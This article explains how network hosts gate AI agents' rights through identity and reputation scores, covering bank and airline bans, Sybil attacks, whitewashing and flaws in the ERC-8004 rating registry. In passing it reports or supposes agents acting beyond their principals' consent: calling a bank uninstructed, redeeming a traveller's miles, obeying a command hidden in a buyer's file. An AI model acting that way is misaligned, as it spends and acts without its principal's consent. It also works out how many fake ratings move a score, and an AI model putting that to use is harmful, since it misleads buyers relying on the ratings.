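# How trust profiles decide what an AI agent may do in a shared network

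## What a trust gate is and what it decides

A trust gate is a rule that the host of a shared network uses to decide what each AI agent may do there. The host is whoever runs the network and can shut accounts out of it. The network may be a marketplace, a project shared by several companies, or a forum such as Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Agents often meet there without having dealt with each other before. The host must decide whether a newcomer may only read, or may also post, vote, trade and vouch for others. Some hosts decide this with a single yes or no. Others keep several scores for each agent and make each right depend on some of them.

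An agent here is a software system built on an AI model that acts in a network through its own account or key. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans, the harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold is further software that gives the model resources such as tools and memory. A principal can replace any of these parts and keep the same account.

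The same study sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. A company that governs every agent in a system can deal with a bad one directly. When several organisations send agents into one environment under agreed rules, a host can run a gate for all of them. The open internet has no central authority, so each party has to run its own gate.

### The bans of October and November 2026

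On 22 October 2026 the news outlet Axios reported that large US banks had found outside AI agents operating in their customers' accounts. Customers had given many of these agents access. Muse, Meta's personal agent, can connect to a bank account through the data-sharing service Plaid, and many users give Plaid their bank login to do this, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Most banks want a human to log in. One senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling agents apart and distinguishing an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

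The banks' measures differed. Nair, Basil and colleagues report in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* that Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents although it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Citi does not let agents log in to customer accounts but allows limited read-only access through approved data-sharing providers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by the major agents each week. It was also building a connection that would let outside agents fetch balances and do research but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

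United Airlines followed on 11 November by banning unauthorised personal agents, both on its own platforms and through travel agencies. Southwest, by contrast, lets ChatGPT users view its flights, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Amazon blocked Muse, while Walmart partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

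The banks shut agents out partly because they could not tell whose agents they were. The direct testimony for this is a second-hand account of what one unnamed official said, but it fits the public statement by Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, that the firm wants "control over authentication and the experience". Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, describes both airlines and banks struggling to tell human customers from their assistants. But United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives different reasons: exposed credentials, unintended purchases, and federal rules that require a human to confirm at check-in that the bags hold no banned substances. Those rules would apply even if the airline knew whose agent was checking in. United may also have a commercial motive. The aviation analyst Henry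 Harteveldt told CBS News that the airline does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers.

There is also little evidence of harm. Axios reporter Madison Mills said the agents were largely following their users' instructions, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, although some did things no user had approved, such as calling a bank with a complaint. IBTimes UK adds that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

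A ban like this is a gate that checks only whether the software came in by an approved channel. If it works, it produces few false admissions (letting in an agent that does harm) and many false refusals (keeping out an agent that would have done no harm). The banks could hardly have made finer distinctions with the information they had. Software that logs in with a customer's password has no account of its own, so it is not yet an agent in the full sense given above. Everything it does goes into the customer's history, so the bank has no separate record to score.

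### From evidence to rights

A finer gate needs a trust profile, which is the set of separate scores that a network holds on one agent. The scores fall under four dimensions:

- The **identity** score measures how strongly the evidence ties the account to a lasting, accountable principal.
- The **reputation** score summarises how the agent behaved in past dealings, going by records or by what others reported.
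- The **community** score measures the standing that an agent has because of which other members vouch for it or deal with it.
- The **engagement** score measures how much, how long and in what way the agent takes part.

An agent *a* has a profile *p*(*a*) = (*I*, *R*, *C*, *E*). The gate is a function *g* that takes the profile and a proposed action *x* and returns permission or refusal. The action must be an input because a host may be willing to let an agent read but not vote.

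Suppose a small logistics firm has an agent on a marketplace where agents buy and sell data-cleaning jobs. The host first collects evidence: a signed credential from the firm, a log of 40 jobs of which buyers accepted 38, recommendations from two older members, and six months of activity. Next it turns the evidence into scores between 0 and 1. Reputation is the share of jobs accepted, 38/40 = 0.95. The other three scores take more judgement, and the host gives 0.9 for identity, 0.4 for community and 0.6 for engagement. Then it applies a rule to each right.

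| Right | What the rule requires | Outcome for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing | Permitted |
| Post | Identity of at least 0.5 | Permitted |
| Trade | Identity of at least 0.8, reputation of at least 0.9 | Permitted |
| Vote | Identity of at least 0.8, community and engagement of at least 0.5 | Refused: community too low |
| Vouch for others | Identity of at least 0.8, reputation of at least 0.9, community of at least 0.7 | Refused: community too low |

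The requirements rise with the damage that a mistake can do. A bad trade hurts one buyer, who can complain. A bad vote affects every member, and a bad vouch brings in further agents that start out with a recommendation they did not deserve. (A real host would also need some way for newcomers to begin, perhaps with very small trades, since an agent with no jobs has no reputation and under this rule could never earn one.)

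Finally, the agent's conduct changes its scores. If buyers reject its next three jobs, its reputation falls to 38/43, or about 0.88, and it loses the right to trade. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for networks without a host. In these networks, the agents themselves check one another's identity and past reputation, negotiate terms and carry out the task, and the outcome informs later decisions about whom to trust.

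All of these scores belong to accounts, and in a Sybil attack one party uses many accounts to pose as independent members, in order to gain influence or escape penalties. The logistics firm could register fifty agents, have them buy and accept one another's jobs until all fifty had good reputations, and then have them vouch for each other and vote as a bloc. Each profile might look unremarkable on its own. The invented rule therefore requires a strong identity score for trading, voting and vouching, which gives the host a chance to see that the same firm is behind all fifty.

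These four dimensions are one way to organize the subject, and no standard prescribes them. Deployed schemes use other names and divisions, as do ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, and a product that the identity-verification company Socure launched on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* (2026), Socure scores three things for each sensitive action. "Identity" covers the agent and whoever is behind it, "authorization" covers whether the agent is permitted to take the action, and "risk" draws on the history of the principal and the agent's operator. The client receives the three scores separately, weights them as it likes, and then allows, limits or denies the action or requires a further check. Community and engagement are not separate categories in Socure's scheme. Authorization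 is not among the four dimensions above, for a reason that the next distinction makes clear. The scoring is still in beta, and the accuracy Socure claims for detecting agents comes from its own laboratory tests.

### Authentication, delegated authority and safety evaluation

Authentication establishes that whoever is logging in has the right key or password. A gate depends on it, since a profile is worthless if anyone can use its account. But authentication doesn't establish who prompted an action or whether the account holder agreed to it. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. A traveller named Sarah gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 miles without Sarah's agreement. Perhaps her husband had asked it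 about a flight, or perhaps an intruder had taken over the account. The login was valid either way, and the airline can confirm only that someone spent the miles.

The airline lacks proof of delegated authority, meaning proof that the principal allowed this particular act. According to Biometric Update's summary, the World Bank and the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, recommend that each grant of authority record in writing the principal, the grantor, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the current status, and whether the agent may delegate further.

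Even if Sarah's agent had carried such a record and it covered the redemption, the airline could still have refused. The principal grants authority and the host grants admission, and an agent can have one without the other. IBTimes UK makes the same point about the banks, noting that a customer may consent to a tool that gets in by a method the bank does not permit. Conversely, a host may let an agent trade when its principal wanted it only to compare prices.

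Who pays for such a mistake is unsettled. Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for overseeing them. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi have told customers they are responsible for the mistakes of any agent they let handle their money. Bank of America is still working out who should be liable for payments that an agent authorises.

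A safety evaluation is further removed from the gate. It tests what a model can do under conditions the testers choose, and its result belongs to the model. Thousands of agents may run on that model for different principals and with different tools. If a host learns that the model can write malicious code, it learns something about all of those agents but very little about which of them will do it. Forty data-cleaning jobs, in turn, do not show that the logistics firm's agent is unable to write malicious code, because no buyer asked it to. Reid and colleagues separate capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. A reputation score bears mostly on reliability, and only for the kind of work the agent has done. A host may well want both kinds of evidence before it gives an agent access to anything valuable.

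### An agent whose model changed yesterday

Some years later, buyers have accepted 380 of the marketplace agent's 400 jobs, so its reputation is still 0.95. Yesterday the logistics firm switched the agent to a different underlying model, but its account, key, credential and scores stayed the same. It is now unclear what the profile is still evidence of.

The identity score remains the most reliable, because the same firm is still responsible for the agent. Part of the reputation score also still applies, since a record of accepted jobs partly reflects which work the firm takes on, how it checks the results, and whether it refunds unhappy buyers. The record also remains relevant to the harness and the scaffold if they are the same. But the new model may interpret an ambiguous request differently, or follow a command hidden in a buyer's file, and the 400 jobs are evidence about such behavior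 only to the extent that the two models behave alike. The members who vouched for the agent had dealt with the old version. The account's age, which counts toward engagement, is unaffected, though a sudden change in the account's activity may be the first outward sign of the new model.

Feedback will correct the score, but slowly, because each failure moves a plain average less when the record is long. Suppose the new model fails at every job. The younger agent, with 38 of 40 jobs accepted, would have lost the right to trade at the third failure, when its reputation fell below 0.9. The older one, with 380 of 400 accepted, drops below 0.9 only at the twenty-third.

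Zhang and colleagues point out that EigenTrust and PowerTrust, two older reputation systems that combine members' local ratings into network-wide scores, assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code. They propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code, and a blockchain identity through which others can hold the agent to account. A host could then see that the code had changed. However, if the model runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor replaces it, a fingerprint of the agent's own code could still miss the change.

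Even if a host learns of the change, wiping the profile would penalise a principal who installed a safer model and give every principal a reason to keep quiet about updates. But if the host leaves the profile alone, a principal can build a record with a careful model and then rely on that record while running a careless one. It seems better to separate what the profile shows about the principal from what it shows about the software. The logistics firm would keep its identity score and its agent could go on reading and posting, but the host would cap the size of its trades until the new model had its own record.

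## Identity: who stands behind an agent

The logistics firm's agent scored 0.9 for identity, mainly because the firm had signed a credential for it. Hosts can also accept other evidence, some of it much weaker.

The weakest form of identity is a bare cryptographic key. The agent generates a pair of keys, publishes one and signs its messages with the other, which it keeps secret. Other members can then check that today's message comes from whoever held the same secret key last month. This stops outsiders from impersonating the agent, as long as the key stays secret, and gives the network something to attach a record to. But it doesn't show who holds the key or how many others they hold, and one person can easily create a thousand. People can also be identified by their bodies and passports, but agents, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, have no biological or legal basis for an identity.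 Some developers see the ease of making keys as an advantage. Kaliya Young, a specialist in decentralised identity, explains in Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) that an identifier with its own key built in needs no central registry, so anyone can create one for an agent.

Control of an internet domain shows a little more. If the firm publishes the agent's key on its website, the host knows that whoever runs the site accepts the agent as theirs. This is stronger evidence when the firm's customers already use the domain, because the firm would not lightly damage its reputation. A domain registered yesterday costs only a few dollars, so its owner loses little by abandoning it.

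A credential from a third party goes further. A bank, a public register or an identity company checks the principal's documents and signs a statement that this key acts for that principal. This gives the host a name and an injured buyer someone to sue. *AI Identity* (2026) describes limits on what such a credential proves. Like Sarah's airline login, it stays valid when an intruder has taken over the agent. Hundreds of running copies can also use one credential at once. When agents pass work along a chain, an impostor can show a copied credential at any link unless something ties the credential to one running machine.

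The other two kinds of evidence don't require anyone to give their name. Proof of personhood shows that a unique human stands behind the account, without showing who it is. A deposit that the host can seize shows only that someone has money to lose, and somebody must judge when the agent has forfeited it.

A high identity score means that somebody will bear the consequences if the agent does harm. That may make principals more careful, but only if they have something to lose. The score is not evidence of good behaviour, since a fully documented firm or an anonymous hobbyist can run either a careful agent or a careless one.

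### Why one party can pass as many

The argument for needing outside evidence goes back to Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which asks whether computers that have never met can work out how many separate parties they are dealing with. In his model, they communicate only by broadcasting messages. Honest parties present one identity each, while dishonest ones present as many as they can. The model otherwise favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. An attack that works under these conditions should therefore also work in a network without those guarantees.

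A party can learn about other parties from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from what others tell it. Douceur assumes there is no trusted agency and examines the other two sources.

A host can test for itself whether two agents belong to different parties, but only by asking them to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. An attacker with ρ times that member's resources can therefore solve ρ puzzles in time (rounded down) and pass as that many members. If the host makes the puzzle easy enough for agents running on old laptops, a data centre can pass as several thousand members.

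The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the same computers to pass under any number of others. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can give each identity a large block of data to keep and repeatedly ask for excerpts, but this fills the members' disks with test data.

The remaining option is to rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers. Suppose the network admits anyone for whom *q* members vouch. Then *q* attackers, or fewer with enough resources to pass as *q*, can vouch for any number of invented members. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of *q* members and collect *q* vouchers for each identity. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, the attacker can gain 20 identities.

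So without an authority, the defence holds only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. The proofs are short and hard to fault, but they don't show that every network without an authority will fail. A network may be able to tolerate attackers limited to 20 identities each. But if it can withstand a third of its identities being bad, it can then withstand only one in sixty of its participants being bad.

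Many systems that seem to have no central authority rely on one implicitly. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a shared storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. He warned that an unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would undermine the system. A network that identifies agents by domain has the same weakness, because it relies on domain registrars, which never agreed to limit each customer to one domain.

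AI agents make it even less plausible to assume equal resources. An attacker who wanted fifty accomplices once had to recruit fifty people, but *AI Identity* observes that the attacker now needs only enough computing power. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identity framework that includes fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour, and claims to prove that the framework resists Sybil attacks under stated cryptographic and system assumptions. If Douceur is right, those assumptions must include an issuer or a scarce resource, and a host should find out which before relying on the proof.

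### Counting principals instead of accounts

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution. It also noted that Douceur does not explain how the authority in his remedy would make sure that each party gets only one certificate.

This problem has a partial answer for humans, because each person has one body and most states already register people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that builds on this. A person enrols with an issuer, for example by showing a passport, and the issuer checks that it has not already given that person a credential. The person can then show any website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site sees a pseudonym that it cannot match to the person's pseudonyms on other sites, even with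 the issuer's help. If a site bans the pseudonym, the person cannot use a credential from the same issuer to return under a new one.

The check for uniqueness does not carry over to agents, because it relies on a person being unable to turn up as two people, and software can be copied. If someone copies an agent's model, memory and keys, the copy will pass any test that the original passes, and neither has a better claim to be the real one. It is also unclear what should count as one agent. Two hundred running copies behind one credential might be a single service answering many customers or two hundred separate voters.

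Principals are easier to count than agents. Under principal binding, every agent account carries proof that a particular principal authorised it, and the network sets limits per principal. If the logistics firm registers fifty agents, the host can let all fifty trade but give them one vote in total. It can also ignore their reviews of one another and suspend them all if one cheats. The firm can still make copies to get more work done, but the copies don't give it more influence.

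The host may not need the principal's name to tell that several agents share one principal. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could show this while keeping the principal anonymous. In one of their examples, a buyer on an auction site uses several personas to make low offers and convince the seller that the item is worth little. A seller who could see that all the offers came from one person would not be fooled. The host could still allow each principal several accounts, such as three, as long as it sets some limit.

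*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a more recent design, shows how difficult it is to protect privacy and keep records at the same time. It builds on the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer. The wallet proves to an issuer that its holder has state-issued identity data, and the issuer returns a limited number of anonymous tokens. The holder's browser spends a token at each participating site. An agent may also spend tokens from its principal's quota, and the site cannot tell the agent from the person. The limit does not hold yet because it depends on wallets that restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. A bigger problem for a trust gate is that the design deliberately prevents sites from linking two visits by the same person, so the tokens can limit the number of visits without letting anyone build a reputation. A network that keeps trust profiles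 would need something closer to the lasting pseudonym that Adler and colleagues propose.

Another gap is that a personhood credential covers a human being, but many principals are companies. One person can own a dozen companies, so unless the host also asks who owns them, anyone who can afford to register another company can get around a per-company limit.

Much of this is still on paper. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, counted 13 proposed Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents, of which two had reached final status. (Drafts sometimes go into use anyway.)

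### What binding costs

The most obvious objection is privacy, because if every agent account names its principal, the host can build a history of everything a person's agents buy, read and say. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, describes an agent that shops, pays and leaves reviews without revealing whom it represents. A shop that cannot tell who its customer is has no basis for discrimination. But the article also points out that a customer who does suffer discrimination loses the evidence needed to prove it.

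Anonymous credentials meet part of this objection. But Adler and colleagues concede that websites could still track people by other means, and that people may speak less freely if they merely fear being identified. Anonymity is also a problem when an agent has done serious damage, because a victim cannot sue a principal whom nobody can identify. A sensible host would probably ask for a name before large trades and accept an anonymous credential for posting.

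Some people cannot get a credential at all. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get a credential and to keep it. One remedy is to leave basic services open and require credentials only for extras. But Adler and colleagues also expect trustworthy principals to verify themselves voluntarily, so that people come to suspect anyone who does not. If they are right, a voluntary credential could become compulsory in practice, and people without papers would be suspected of hiding something.

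The third drawback is dependence on the issuer. A careless or corrupt issuer can create any number of false principals, and a hostile government can deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues therefore want several competing issuers, but this loosens the limit on how many agents one person can run. If a network accepts four issuers and allows three agents per credential, a person with a credential from each can run twelve. Competition may not last. Porcelli cites a measurement showing that in US states that require websites to check visitors' ages, a single provider serves over 60% of the sites that do so.

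### Starting again under a new name

Hosts that decide against binding face whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The standard analysis is Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Players occasionally make mistakes.

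With permanent names, players can follow a simple rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The average payoff then comes close to 1. With free names the rule fails, because a player can cheat, collect 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then a single accidental move would end cooperation for everyone.

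A system can deter cheating by requiring newcomers to cooperate even though established players cheat them in some rounds. Suppose α is 0.1, the population is large and mistakes are very rare. A player who cheats gains 1 and has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game next round, now as a newcomer. If established players cheat newcomers in that round, the player loses 2 by meeting an established player (the likely case) or 1 by meeting a fellow newcomer, whom they could have exploited as an established player. The average loss is 1.9. If established players cheat newcomers in 58.5% of rounds, the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9, or just over 1, which cancels the gain.

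Newcomers who have done nothing wrong face the same penalty, which is the "social cost" in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do substantially better. The best average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this case. The overall loss is small, but it falls mostly on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick found the same pattern in real markets. Sellers on eBay waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and when people traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

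A host can apply the same reasoning with simpler numbers. Suppose a new identity costs 2, each round of probation means forgoing 1 in earnings, and an agent can gain 8 once by cheating and then start again under a new identity. With five rounds of probation, restarting costs 2 + 5 = 7, so cheating is profitable. With ten rounds, restarting costs 12 and the agent loses money by cheating. Seven rounds is the minimum needed to make cheating unprofitable, but every honest newcomer has to serve those rounds too.

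Two things can upset this calculation. One is that the gain from cheating tends to grow with trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital. A better and longer record brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. If buyers trust the agent with enough money that it could steal 20, ten rounds will not deter it.

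The other applies specifically to agents. The calculation assumes that the cheat serves probation afterwards and loses earnings in the meantime. But an agent's principal could open spare accounts in advance and put them through probation while the main account earns as usual. A spare then costs 2 plus the expense of running it, so cheating for a gain of 8 is worthwhile again. Probation therefore deters much less when one party can run many accounts at once, which is a strong argument for binding accounts to principals.

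Hosts can also charge an entry fee. In the Friedman and Resnick model, a fee works like dues without the lost cooperation, and the host could share out the proceeds. But people value money differently. If losing a given sum bothers a wealthy player a hundredth as much as a poor one, a fee high enough to deter the wealthy player shuts the poor one out. A refundable deposit is better for honest members, but it needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. It also has a cost for honest members. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake can raise the cost of honest work and change how much effort an agent puts into it.

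Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once, an early version of the personhood credential. They explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant now has a certified pseudonym that the issuer doesn't know. People may still use throwaway names, but others will distrust them. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation, and newcomers with a certified pseudonym don't have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation.

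The host still has to decide how widely one identifier should apply. The identifier might cover a single category of auctions, a whole auction site, or every auction site on the internet. A wider scope makes a bad record harder to escape, but it lets strangers connect activities that a person would rather keep apart.

### When a good name changes hands

A cheat may be able to buy a new reputation instead of earning one. In the example above, an account that has already finished probation saves its buyer 12. If such accounts sell for 5, a cheat who expects to gain 8 makes a profit of 3, and more rounds of probation help only if they raise the market price. Principals who are about to leave will be willing to sell, since a good record is worth little to them. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones. Names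 then become a weaker sign of skill, though they remain informative.

A bare key offers no protection against a secret sale, because the buyer's signatures look exactly like the seller's. Binding the key to a registered principal helps if the host continues to hold that principal responsible. A firm that secretly sold its agent's key would then answer for whatever the buyer did with it, which gives firms good reason to refuse such sales, or at least to charge a great deal.

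Renting is harder to stop. Porcelli reports that some people on Idena, a network that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, rented out their keys to others who controlled many accounts. Someone who never meant to use the network has little to lose by renting out their place in it. Adler and colleagues recommend credentials that expire or that holders must periodically renew in person or with a document, so that a renter has to keep going back to the owner. A limit per credential also helps. If each credential allows one vote, a party that wants fifty votes must find fifty willing people.

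Some sales are legitimate. The logistics firm might sell its data-cleaning business, including the agent. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-7857, a proposed Ethereum standard that represents an agent as a token of the kind people already trade, with its model and other data attached in encrypted form. An open sale gives the host the reverse of the problem it had when the firm changed the agent's model. The software is the same, so its 380 accepted jobs are still good evidence of what it can do, but the new principal may choose different work, check the results less carefully or refuse refunds. The host should ask the buyer for a credential of its own and recalculate the identity score. It could keep displaying the job record, marked with the date of the sale, and cap the agent's trades as it did after the change of model.

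## Reputation: what a record of past conduct shows

The logistics firm's agent has a reputation of 0.95 because buyers accepted 380 of its 400 jobs. A plain mean like this is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores the length of the record. An agent whose only job was accepted has a mean of 1 and ranks above the logistics firm's agent.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that deals with this. If an agent has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its score is

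(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula in effect starts every agent with one good outcome and one bad one, so a newcomer scores 0.5. One good job raises the score to 2/3, and eight good jobs without a failure raise it to the 0.9 that the marketplace requires for trading. When buyers had accepted 38 of its 40 jobs, the firm's agent would have scored 39/42, or 0.93.

The added 1 and 2 in the formula come from a starting assumption. Jøsang and Ismail treat the agent as having a fixed but unknown chance *p* of doing a job well, and first assume that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each outcome then makes some values more plausible and others less. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the plausibility of a given *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average.

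### Same score, different confidence

Suppose one agent has 8 good outcomes and no bad ones, and another has 80 good and 8 bad. Both score 0.9 (9/10 and 81/90), but the longer record deserves more confidence. The score *m* is the mean of a beta distribution with variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(*r* + *s* + 3), where *r* and *s* are the numbers of good and bad outcomes. The variance is 0.09/11 for the short record and 0.09/91 for the long one, giving standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.03.

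A host may find it easier to think about the risk of a bad agent. With the short record, there is a 13% chance that the agent's true success rate is below 0.8. (For eight jobs with no failures, this is 0.8 to the ninth power.) With the long record, the chance is 0.4%. One more failure would take the agent with the short record down to 0.82, but the agent with the long record only down to 0.89.

A host that stores only the score loses this information. If it keeps *r* and *s*, it can set a rule such as "at most a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.8". The agent with 88 jobs passes, but the one with 8 would need 13 jobs without a failure to pass.

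These calculations assume that *p* stays the same, which is doubtful once a principal has changed the agent's model. Jøsang and Ismail offer a forgetting factor for such cases. The host multiplies the old *r* and *s* by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.98, even a very long record counts for no more than 50 jobs. If the marketplace had used this factor and the agent's 20 rejections were evenly spread, the agent would have lost the right to trade at the new model's second failure in a row, instead of the twenty-third. But forgetting also means that a bad agent's old failures eventually count for little, and an honest agent that fails 5% of the time will now and then lose its rights through bad luck.

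The formula's other assumption is that the ratings are independent. It adds up feedback from different raters, and Jøsang and Ismail state that nobody's verdict may count twice. In an early case they mention, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making some honest sales. A host can give less weight to raters with poor reputations, or more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. Neither measure would necessarily have stopped this fraud, because two of the men already had good reputations when they tried it.

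Even honest ratings can mislead if many outcomes go unrated. Jøsang and Ismail note that people often don't bother to give feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to get. A marketplace avoids much of this problem if it logs every acceptance and rejection rather than relying on voluntary reports.

### A public registry of ratings

On a marketplace, the host controls who may rate whom. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries, is meant to work without a host. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in *ERC-8004* in August, and the registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Copies followed within days on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains that can run the same programs.

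The design has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token, which its owner can transfer, and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry holds feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a job and comparing the results. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no validation registry in operation on the three chains by mid-May 2026, so in practice the reputation registry had to serve both purposes.

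A feedback record contains the agent's number, the rater's address, a value that may be positive or negative, and up to two free-text tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with further details, including proof of payment. Raters can revoke their feedback, which marks the record without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply. Quicknode, which runs an explorer for the registries, warns that anyone who steals a key can post ratings from the owner's address.

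The reputation registry lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, even someone who has never dealt with the agent. Early drafts required the agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, and a later draft on Ethereum's standards site also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. Authorisation would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but it would also have let an agent refuse permission to a customer who seemed likely to complain.

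### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and some payment data. The table lists their main results.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
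| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. Over half of those on Ethereum have no link to a description. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have a valid file, but 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain, share one stock sentence about a trading agent. Even the share of functional agents may be too high, because it counts the services listed in the files, whether or not they respond. Placeholders aren't necessarily fraudulent, since people may reserve an identity for later and some platforms register agents in bulk for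 their users. Nookplot, one such platform, appears to have transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it registered on Base.

For agents that do have ratings, Xiong and colleagues ask whether a buyer could rely on the average. They set four conditions: the values must be comparable, a few hostile ratings must not be enough to move the score arbitrarily, each rating must come from a real dealing, and manipulation must cost more than it gains. They conclude that the registry meets none of them.

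The values are not comparable because the standard lets developers choose what to record. Some values are ratings out of 100, while others are yes-or-no answers, response times or revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values exceed 100, and 730 of these are revenues. A buyer could select a single tag, but even then the scales differ. Values tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, and the middle half run from 4 to 86, which suggests that some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

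Some agents state that they are registered on more than one chain. If the scores measured something lasting about an agent, agents that score high on one chain should tend to score high on the other. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation for 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, or for 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. Nobody has verified that the paired registrations belong to the same agents, and the chains' raters use different tags, so the lack of correlation may partly reflect mismatched data. Either way, a buyer on one chain can learn little from a score on another.

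### How many ratings it takes to move a score

The registry's summary function returns a plain mean and accepts values as large as 10^38, so one rating can outweigh any number of others. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, an attacker can move the mean to any target *τ* by submitting the value (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to 0.

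An obvious remedy is to cap values at 100, but an attacker can then submit several top ratings. With *k* of them the new mean is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this to at least *τ* and solving for *k* gives

*k* ≥ *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 84 needs 20 × 6/10 = 12 top ratings to reach 90. To reach 95 it needs 20 × 11/5 = 44. More honest ratings make the attack dearer, but only in proportion to their number.

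Most agents have very few ratings. Rated agents average two each on Ethereum and just over four on Base. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one more rating, of 100, to raise its average to 90 (2 × 5/10 = 1). Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues find that the median agent on every chain needs one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents need no more than five.

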